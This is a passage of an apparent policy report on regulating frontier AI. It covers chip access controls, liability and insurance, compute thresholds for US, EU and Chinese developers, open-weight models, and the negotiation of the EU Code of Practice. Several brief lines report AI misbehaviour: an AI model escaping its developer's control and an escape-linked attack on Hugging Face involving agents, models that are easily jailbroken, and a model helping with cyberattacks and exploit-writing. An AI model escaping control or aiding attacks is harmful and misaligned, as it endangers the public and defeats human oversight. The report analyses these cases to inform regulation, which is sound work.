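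Slower AI development would harm patients if it delayed medical advances. Sacks compares testing before release to queuing at the DMV, the office that issues driving licences, and says new drugs and aircraft take years to get approved. Amodei, who wants such testing, writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors found a cure for a few years later.

Estimates of the economic cost are less persuasive. Schruers's trade group claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The figure depends on the group's own assumptions and covers all state AI laws, so it is little help in judging the few that apply to frontier developers.

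Early rules might lock in precautions that don't work, but legislators can replace a bad law. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements", so easy revision can also weaken a law. A lack of rules can become entrenched too. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, opposes a proposed three-year federal ban on state AI laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

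### Controlling access to chips

Anyone who accepts these objections still needs some way to restrain a careless developer, such as Belfield's proposal to deny advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight. Before a large training run, a company would have to argue that the run was acceptably safe. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and auditors could send cryptographic challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run.

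Such a system could stop a developer that ignores criticism and treats fines as a business expense. It is also easier to enforce than most technology controls because few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. For goods under the main nuclear export controls, the number ranges from 6 to 59.

Belfield admits that the case is weaker if more computing power stops producing better models, if better algorithms reduce the need for it, or if companies can spread training over many sites. Refusing to sell new chips also would not stop a developer that already owns enough.

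American export controls show some of the practical problems, although they restrict chips by country and so don't restrain a careless American company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole the department addressed only in November. That month it also added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for suspected smuggling since at least 2025, to its trade blacklist.

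### Agreements between states

Belfield would extend the same idea to countries. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check how each state regulates frontier AI, and states without a certified system could not import advanced chips. A government that had tolerated a reckless company would then have a strong reason to control it.

An agreement of this kind depends on domestic minimum standards, so it has many of the same problems. It would not restrain a country that refuses to join and makes its own chips. A country that joins but inspects its companies badly may be just as dangerous. Sacks doubts that China would take part, and Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

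Belfield also considers a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models at highly secure sites. The project could eventually absorb its competitors, and a careless company that joined would no longer run its own project. Countries outside the alliance could continue their own training unless they reached an agreement with it.

### Liability and insurance

Sacks would rely on product liability. He argues that companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models make a damaging cyberattack possible. Liability doesn't require a regulator to decide in advance which precautions are best, and it applies to small companies as well as large ones.

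A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with assets of $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $20 million. It would therefore reject a $50 million precaution that removed the danger entirely, though the benefit to the public is twenty times the cost. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Liability gives it too little reason to be careful, and gives even less to a developer beyond the reach of the courts. Liability also adds no incentive to prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

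Insurance could reduce this problem. If the law required the same developer to carry $20 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $200 million. The $50 million precaution would then pay for itself, provided the insurer could see its effect and cut the premium. If the insurer couldn't tell, the developer would pay the same premium either way and might take even less care because the insurer would bear the loss (moral hazard).

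*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether the benefit of insurance outweighs the moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company, which he says did not fund the research. Insurers have sometimes inspected their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced risks to win business and encouraged box-ticking. Trout therefore recommends a narrow legal mandate under which one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers, would cover a few major developers for catastrophes. Under that ownership, careful developers would share the losses caused by a careless one, which would give them a financial reason to police it.

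Trout's mandate would itself be a minimum standard, one that requires developers to carry insurance. Legislators would still have to decide which developers it covered, and the insurer would have to estimate the same risks that regulators find hard to measure. Without a mandate, the least careful developer could go uninsured.

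## Whether the laws reach the least careful developers at home and abroad

The American and European laws identify frontier developers mainly by training compute. Companies rarely publish this figure, but outsiders can often estimate it. By these estimates, xAI falls under all of the laws, most Chinese developers fall outside the American ones, and several Chinese models are very close to the EU's threshold. Even where a law applies, a regulator may have little power over a company in Hangzhou or Beijing.

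### Estimating training compute

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model learns from). For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Many of the largest models are now "mixtures of experts", which send each token through a small part of the network, so only the active parameters count.

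Mistral says its Large 4 model has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 2.94 × 10^11 operations. A model of that size crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens and the American threshold of 10^26 at about 340 trillion.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of active parameters. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which works out to 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below the EU threshold. This figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields and combined their skills in one model. The AI Act counts later training too, so the model is over the threshold if this work added slightly more than 3% to the pre-training total.

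The phone maker Xiaomi is further below the EU threshold. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports 42 billion active parameters and 30 trillion pre-training tokens for the Pro model, which works out to 7.6 × 10^24 operations. Xiaomi would have to train it on another 9.7 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Its reinforcement learning used at most 3.7 billion tokens per step, so even 1,000 steps would close only about half the gap, counting the computation used to generate the model's answers. Whether the model reaches the threshold then depends on how much training Xiaomi did between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

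### What the thresholds mean for efficient developers

A developer that gets the same abilities from fewer active parameters moves further below the compute threshold, though its model is no less dangerous. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates at most 16 billion parameters and, before post-training, performs as well as V4-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests. A model of that size could train on 104 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 operations, and on more than 1,000 trillion before reaching 10^26.

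DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind the best closed models. If that is right, a model a few months behind the frontier can be trained with about a tenth of the computing power at which the American laws begin to apply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that SB 53 would miss DeepSeek's models. Yet in US government tests, those models were far easier to hijack and jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

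Some developers also save computing power through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Anthropic has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model. California's definition counts the operations a developer uses to train its own model, so a developer that distilled Claude would not have to count the operations Anthropic used to train Claude.

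Larger training runs will bring more models under the American laws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, assuming past growth continues. The threshold would then apply to more companies, but those that train models efficiently might still stay below it.

Goodwin notes that California's annual review of the thresholds must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can work out its active parameters from them, but not how many tokens it trained on. Where such details are missing, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, this method gives 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure is 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator that relied on test scores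 alone would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

### Eight developers and the laws

Training compute for two more Chinese models has to be estimated. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters, so the model would cross 10^25 operations at about 16 trillion training tokens. Its much smaller predecessor used 15.5 trillion, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion, as Xiaomi did with its Pro model, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^25. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) lists 40 billion active parameters, so that model would cross the same line at about 42 trillion tokens.

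The three state laws share a column in the table because their thresholds are the same. Epoch AI estimated the compute for xAI, Meta, Mistral's Large 2, Alibaba and Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, and the other figures for compute come from the rule of thumb.

| Developer | Deciding estimate | California, New York, Illinois | EU Article 53 | EU Article 55 (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok-3: 4.6 × 10^26; revenue above $500 million, including X | Covered, all duties | Covered | Covered |
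| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10^25; Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25; revenue above $160 billion | Uncertain, probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Mistral | Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25; Large 4 reaches 10^26 at 340 trillion tokens | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro: 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Not covered | Covered | Uncertain, probably covered |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 72B: 7.9 × 10^24, with larger models since; revenue above $130 billion | Uncertain | Covered | Uncertain |
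| Z.ai | GLM-5 reaches 10^25 at 42 trillion tokens; GLM-4-Plus: 3.6 × 10^25, inferred from test scores | Not covered | Covered | Uncertain |
| Moonshot AI | K3 reaches 10^25 at 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at 160 trillion | Not covered | Covered | Uncertain, probably covered |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 7.6 × 10^24 before later training; revenue about $50 billion | Not covered | Covered | Uncertain |

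xAI is the clearest case. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26, and xAI merged in 2025 with the social network X, whose revenue alone is enough to make it a large developer.

Meta's position under the state laws is less certain. Its revenue is hundreds of times the revenue threshold, but Epoch AI's preliminary compute estimate for Behemoth is only about half the 10^26 operations threshold. The laws would cover Meta if it trained a later model with twice as much compute. Brookings counts Meta among the five to eight companies that SB 53 covers, but claims that no current model comes near the compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 contradicts that claim.

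Compute also determines whether most of the duties apply to Alibaba and Xiaomi, because both earn far more than $500 million a year. A start-up such as Moonshot could use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and still earn too little for most of them to apply.

The revenue test leaves the same gap inside the United States. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could pay for a very large training run and still not count as a large developer.

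The EU's law reaches furthest. Article 53 applies to all eight developers because they all make models available to Europeans. None of the five Chinese developers is on the European Commission's list of companies that signed the Code of Practice.

### Legal power over foreign companies

The AI Act requires a company outside Europe to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's documentation available for regulators, answers their questions, and must resign if the company appears to be breaking the act. Providers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek published V4-Pro's weights, so it may need a representative only if post-training added that last 3%.

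The act also has a rule against moving AI work abroad to escape it. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that the act applies to a company outside the EU that uses an AI system if people in the EU use the output. A European bank couldn't avoid the act by having a foreign subsidiary run the system and send back the results. But the rule does not cover a model that a developer tests or uses only in its own laboratory abroad, because the results don't reach Europe.

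The Commission, which can order a model off the market, has begun to look at companies outside Europe and the United States. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission's first information requests also went to companies in Asia.

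American states have less power over foreign companies. A state's courts can usually hear a case against an outside company only if the company deliberately did business there and the case arises from that business. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court allowed a Californian to sue a Canadian company in California because it had knowingly taken data from his device there. A Chinese developer that sells Californians access to its models might meet the same test. It is less clear whether publishing weights that Californians can download would be enough.

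If California won such a case, it would still have to collect the penalty. Courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's penalties, so the state would probably need to find assets the developer held in the United States. Neither problem arises with xAI or Meta, which have offices, staff and data centres there.

### DeepSeek and Clearview in Europe

European privacy regulators have already tried to enforce their rules against foreign AI companies. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order did not stop people from downloading the model's weights.

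A year later, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can produce false information. DeepSeek had at first denied being subject to European law, but it ended up negotiating with an Italian regulator. The clearer warning was a modest concession that would have cost the company very little.

Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from online photographs, shows how weak a fine can be. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed about €96 million in penalties on the company. Clearview does not appear to have paid. It argued that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the EU's privacy law did not apply to it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, saying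 that European authorities had found no way to enforce the penalties.

Clearview said it had no customers in Europe, so a ban from the European market would not have hurt it much either. The Dutch regulator responded by considering whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

Clearview had to take an American case more seriously because it is an American company with assets that American courts can reach. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in an Illinois state court under the state's biometric privacy law, though it is not based in Illinois. It agreed not to sell access to its database of faces to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

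A foreign company that does a lot of business in Europe is easier to pressure, but it may still not cooperate. The law firm Sorainen (2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that Temu, a Chinese-owned online shop, failed to comply with several requests for information about its EU activities. Temu sells to millions of Europeans, so it has a lot to lose by not complying.

### Banned airlines and inspected ships

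Access rules have worked better in aviation. Since 2006 the EU has published a list of airlines that it bans from its airspace for poor safety. It can ban all of a country's airlines if it doubts that the country's authorities supervise them properly. In July 2007, after a series of accidents, it banned all Indonesian airlines. Indonesia passed a new aviation law in 2009, and that year the EU lifted the ban on four airlines, including Garuda, the national carrier. Garuda resumed flights to Amsterdam in 2010. The EU cleared the last Indonesian airlines in 2018.

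The ban put pressure on the Indonesian government as well as on its airlines, which is the effect Belfield wants from denying chips to states without a certified regulator. Such bans haven't worked everywhere, and more than a hundred airlines are still on the list. Indonesia's recovery also had other causes, including the US aviation authority's downgrade of the country's safety rating in 2007.

European ports use a similar method with foreign ships. Under an agreement that European maritime authorities signed in Paris in 1982, inspectors can board a foreign ship and detain it until its owner repairs serious defects. If a ship sails under a flag with a poor safety record and inspectors detain it more than twice in three years, EU ports refuse it entry for at least three months. Detentions under the agreement fell from more than 9% of inspections in 2000 to about 4% in recent years. Some of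 the worst ships may have moved to other routes, so shipping safety probably improved less than the detention rate did.

Access rules protect Europeans less well when a danger can reach them from outside. Banning an unsafe airline keeps its planes away from European airports, but a ship can pollute a coast without entering a port. In 2002 the tanker *Prestige*, on its way from the Baltic to Singapore, broke up off Spain and covered much of the Galician coast in oil. An AI model that escapes its developer's control in China could also harm Europeans, even if nobody had offered it for sale in Europe.

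Market access is also worth more to some developers than to others. A company that earns 4% of its revenue in Europe will do better to leave than to accept a duty that costs it 5% of its revenue. Once it has left, it can go on training more dangerous models, and the AI Act no longer gives it any reason to take care.

### Controls that affect training abroad

Restrictions on chips can affect a developer that sells nothing in the country imposing them. The US rule of November 2026 on overseas data centres requires licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot rents most of its training capacity and prefers foreign providers. According to people who spoke to The Business Times, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Z.ai's next flagship model could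 be delayed into 2027.

Delaying a developer doesn't make it more careful. The American rule restricts Chinese companies as a group, so Moonshot could not regain access to chips by testing its models more thoroughly. A rule that granted chips in return for independent testing would give Moonshot a reason to test more, but it would also mean supplying a competitor of American companies.

Moonshot is now looking for computing power in Europe. If it trained a model there, officials would have a data centre within their territory, even if Moonshot never sold the model to Europeans. But the AI Act bases a provider's duties on where it offers a model, regardless of where the computers are.

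### What China requires of its own developers

Chinese rules matter most for models that never leave China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that these rules are strict in some respects. Under measures that took effect in 2023, a company must register a generative AI service that can influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. California's SB 53 has no comparable approval step.

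The Chinese assessment covers different dangers, however. A company must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights, but the measures do not require it to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to a model that a company used only for its own research.

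China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it is not binding. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the internet regulator published a third version in September 2026, extending it to AI agents and open-source models.

Precautions against catastrophe are therefore largely voluntary. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to assess their models for safety before release. Earlier that year, Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, had joined an international commitment in Seoul under which companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not done so. They also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results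 of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results.

Chinese officials can act forcefully when they see a threat to the state. In September 2026, regulators visited the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot and questioned senior executives, according to a report cited in The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. They were investigating whether the companies had sent users' data through Anthropic's models and exposed sensitive military or police information. A government that can do this could also enforce safety tests, much more easily than the European Commission could. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require its frontier developers to evaluate catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks.

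China may instead keep its best models at home. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* describes talks between officials and companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced systems. A Chinese expert panel suggested that developers either withhold the most sensitive models from the public or offer them only within China. Such a rule would make these models harder for foreign criminals to misuse. It would also take them off the EU market, so the AI Act's duties would no longer apply to them, although an accident with one could still harm people in Europe.

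## Open-weight models and the limits of a developer's duty

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and several other developers publish the weights of their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it. The developer cannot recall those copies or see what people do with them, so duties that apply after release have little effect.

Customers can use a closed model only through servers that its developer controls. If the developer finds criminals using the model, it can block their accounts, add a filter or take the model offline. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Users can also remove safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

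In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but about a week later somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to take down copies, but it could not get back those that people had already downloaded.

Open weights also have benefits that a ban would remove. AISI notes that users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to their task, and rely on a version that nobody can alter or discontinue.

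### The European exemption

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret that exemption narrowly. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence doesn't qualify if it forbids commercial use or makes companies pay once they have a certain number of users. It may still forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate and treats users equally.

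A model with systemic risk loses the exemption and falls under Article 55, but some of that article's duties make little sense after release. The provider can evaluate the model and reduce its risks before publishing the weights. Afterwards, it has nothing left to protect from theft, and it may never hear about a serious incident on somebody else's computer. The Commission can order a recall, but the provider can stop only its own distribution of the model.

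A developer that releases an open-weight model can also reduce the security that the EU's Code of Practice requires of its competitors. A model is exempt from the code's security commitment if a more capable model is available for anyone to download. The exemption is sensible because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model.

### Duties of those who modify a model

Someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25 operations.

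Few modifications use anywhere near a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A business that trained a model with 49 billion active parameters on a billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.9 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of that amount.

The one-third rule spares small businesses duties they could hardly meet, but training compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. Someone could weaken a model's safeguards without coming near the compute limit. The original developer has no control over this, and the modifier would normally have no duties as a provider. The rule may allow exceptions. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes it as a general presumption and says the Commission will assess significant changes case by case.

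A modifier that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the model poses systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

### Excluding Europe by contract

A developer that uploads a model to a public website normally places it on the EU market and remains its provider, even if another company runs the site. The developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider.

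That company would then be responsible for a model it did not train. It might not know what data the developer used, and it could not change how the developer had tested the model before release. Many companies would therefore choose another model. The developer would have escaped its European duties without making the model any safer, and a criminal outside Europe could still use it to attack a European hospital.

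Meta used such an exclusion for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images, released in September 2024, and for Llama 4 in April 2025. Its terms gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for withholding such models, though the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

The terms did allow Europeans to use products that contained the models, so an American company could build Llama 4 into an app and offer it in Europe. Under the later guidelines, it is doubtful that Meta had "clearly excluded" that use, so Meta might have remained the provider. Llama's licence would also not have qualified for the open-source exemption, because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission.

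Meta now releases both closed and open models. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an interface to Meta's servers. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights, as the Hindustan Times reported.

### Open weights under California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to modify or copy, so a frontier developer that publishes weights must also publish a transparency report. A large frontier developer must also follow its safety framework. But the framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights, and the developer must report an incident only after discovering it, which might never happen with an open model.

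Someone who slightly modifies a downloaded frontier model would not become a frontier developer, because the original developer's operations do not count towards the modifier's total. By the earlier estimates, the leading Chinese open models are below the threshold anyway.

The proposed duty to show in advance that a large system can be shut down would conflict more sharply with open-weight release, because no developer could promise that for copies on other people's computers. Legislators would have to exempt those copies or effectively ban developers from releasing the weights of models the rule covers.

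### What a lead of a few months is worth

A strict standard for the leading closed models protects the public from misuse only until an open model can do the same things. Epoch AI estimated how long that takes. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the earlier model's.

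The real gap between open and closed models may be longer. Epoch AI points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that the leading closed labs sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

AISI put the gap for cyberattacks at four to seven months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on a simulated attack. The gap had been six to ten months in AISI's tests of open models from 2025.

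Open models had still not fully caught up in later tests. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, though it used a different set of tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American government tests in which Moonshot's K3 beat GLM-5.2 but stayed well behind the leading US models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

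Suppose a new ability creates a 1% monthly risk of catastrophe once criminals can use it freely, and a standard prevents all misuse of closed models. Without the standard, the risk over two years is 21.4%. With it, the risk is 18.2% if there is a four-month gap before an equally capable open model appears, and 15.7% if the gap is seven months.

The delay removes a larger share of the risk if defenders use it well. If they could remove the danger completely within four months, the two-year risk would be 3.9% without the standard and zero with it. Software companies can fix many weaknesses in that time, but preparing for an engineered pandemic would probably take much longer.

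Even for software, defenders may have less time than the gap suggests. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

A standard for closed models gives more lasting protection against accidents inside the leading companies, such as the escape that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If better precautions had prevented that attack, the release of an open model six months later would not have undone the benefit. But the open model could cause its own accident, which a standard for closed models alone would not prevent. OpenAI's proposal to Congress would not restrict open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly have not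 covered them so far either.

### Scrutiny and defence

Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the AI risk-management organisation SaferAI called this overstated and said the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He pointed out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

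Both can be right about different organisations. A technology company with its own security staff can start using a new model within hours, but a small hospital may not have anyone who could. The example also doesn't show that the defence needed open weights. A closed model might have worked as well if its developer had given Hugging Face access and allowed it to be used for this work.

Openness more clearly helps scrutiny. Researchers can study how a model works internally, and a regulator can test it without the developer's cooperation. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks when it came out, though much less capable than the strongest closed American models. Such tests can reveal that a developer's safety claims are false, but people may have downloaded thousands of copies by then.

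### Tests before release, hosting sites and cloud providers

A duty has the most effect before release, while the developer still controls the weights. A law could require every developer to test what its model can do without safeguards, since users may remove them, and to keep the weights private if the model proves too dangerous. The developer could still offer the model through its own servers. It could also offer a model only through its servers for the first six months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared, which would give defenders more time.

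The developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users who remove the model's safeguards can get less of that material from it.

Mistakes in testing are harder to correct when a model is open. AISI says its tests probably underestimate slightly what open models can do, because it did not try to get their best possible performance. If a test misses a dangerous ability and the developer discovers it two months later, the developer can withdraw a closed model at once, but people who have an open one might keep using it for two years. The case for a stricter test before open release rests on this difference. A testing duty also depends on legal power over the developer, and many of the leading open models come from China.

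Regulators could also act through hosting sites, because most people download models from a few of them. A law could require sites such as Hugging Face to refuse models that lack a test report, or to remove models when a regulator orders it. Under the AI Act, a developer currently remains responsible for a model it uploads to somebody else's site. Rules for hosting sites would make dangerous models harder for casual users to find, but determined users could get them elsewhere. Developers can release models without a hosting site, as Mistral did in December 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network.

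Cloud providers could exercise some control over the largest open models after release, because these models need expensive hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Many users therefore rent computers or pay a company that already runs the model. Both kinds of provider could check customers' identities and refuse to run models that had failed a safety test. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers, along with reports on large training runs.

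Checking how customers use a model would be more intrusive and would take away some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive. Criminals and hostile governments could also avoid these checks by using their own machines, which gets easier as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year. Control through cloud providers may therefore delay misuse of a given ability by about a year, which is longer than the gap between closed and open models.

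## How negotiation set the level of the standard: the EU Code of Practice and New York's law

The EU's AI Act leaves most details of its safety duties to the Code of Practice, which would have been of little use if few companies had signed it. New York's legislators could pass the RAISE Act without any company's consent, though companies could still lobby the governor. Both texts changed considerably before they were final.

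### Why consent lowers a standard

A company has no reason to sign a code that costs it more than refusing would. If the drafters want every company to sign, the code can be no stricter than the most reluctant company will accept. Suppose five companies would spend at most €2 million, €10 million, €12 million, €15 million and €20 million a year on following a code. All five will sign only if the code costs each of them no more than €2 million a year. If the drafters can do without one signature, the limit rises to €10 million. Similarly, the lowest dyke on Hirshleifer's island sets the level of protection for everybody.

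A binding law behind the code makes refusal more expensive. A company will then sign a code that costs it up to

g + qL

where g is what it would spend for goodwill alone, L is what the law would cost it if it didn't sign, and q is the probability that the regulator enforces the law against it. Suppose the most reluctant company would spend €2 million for goodwill. If it didn't sign, lawyers, inspections and its own methods of compliance would cost €12 million. With certain enforcement, it will accept a code that costs €14 million. If it sees only a one-in-four chance of enforcement, its limit falls to €5 million.

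In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to a provider whether or not it signs the code. The Act also allowed the European Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Both facts strengthened the drafters' position. But the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so a company negotiating in early 2025 might reasonably have estimated q to be well below one.

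### From the first draft to the final code

The Commission's AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. It chose them for their expertise and independence, and they were not allowed to have a financial interest in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical safety measures.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in March 2025. The Commission published the final code on 10 July, ten weeks after the act's deadline. The chairs received 354 comments on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops for the companies and met national governments and members of the European Parliament.

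The table follows six provisions of the safety chapter up to the final text, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each entry compares a version with the previous one unless it names another. Two entries for the March draft rely on descriptions by its critics. The description of the list of risks comes from a letter by seven MEPs, reported in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and that of near misses (events that almost became serious incidents) comes from an industry paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*.

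| Provision | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Neutral: "large-scale, illegal discrimination" stays on the list with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of oversight | Weaker: assessing various risks to rights and democracy becomes "entirely voluntary" (MEPs) | Slightly stronger: four named risks, plus a search for others that includes risks to fundamental rights |
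| External evaluation before release | Weaker: required only if the model may add risk or the company has "insufficient relevant internal expertise" | Stronger: required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Slightly weaker: "somewhat reduced scope" (CSIS) |
| Exemption for models similar to safe ones | Weaker: covers a model without "additional risk beyond that of" models already on the EU market | Stronger: the model must be "sufficiently safe" | Neutral: the model must have a "safe equivalent" (CSIS) |
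| Publication of safety frameworks | Weaker: companies may redact "sensitive commercial information" | Weaker: companies publish information only "where necessary" | Neutral: companies publish a summary, again only where necessary |
| Incident deadlines | Neutral: "without undue delay", with reports of near misses "encouraged" | Stronger: companies must "keep track of, document, and report" near misses (industry paper) | Stronger than December on timing, with deadlines of two to 15 days; weaker than March on near misses |
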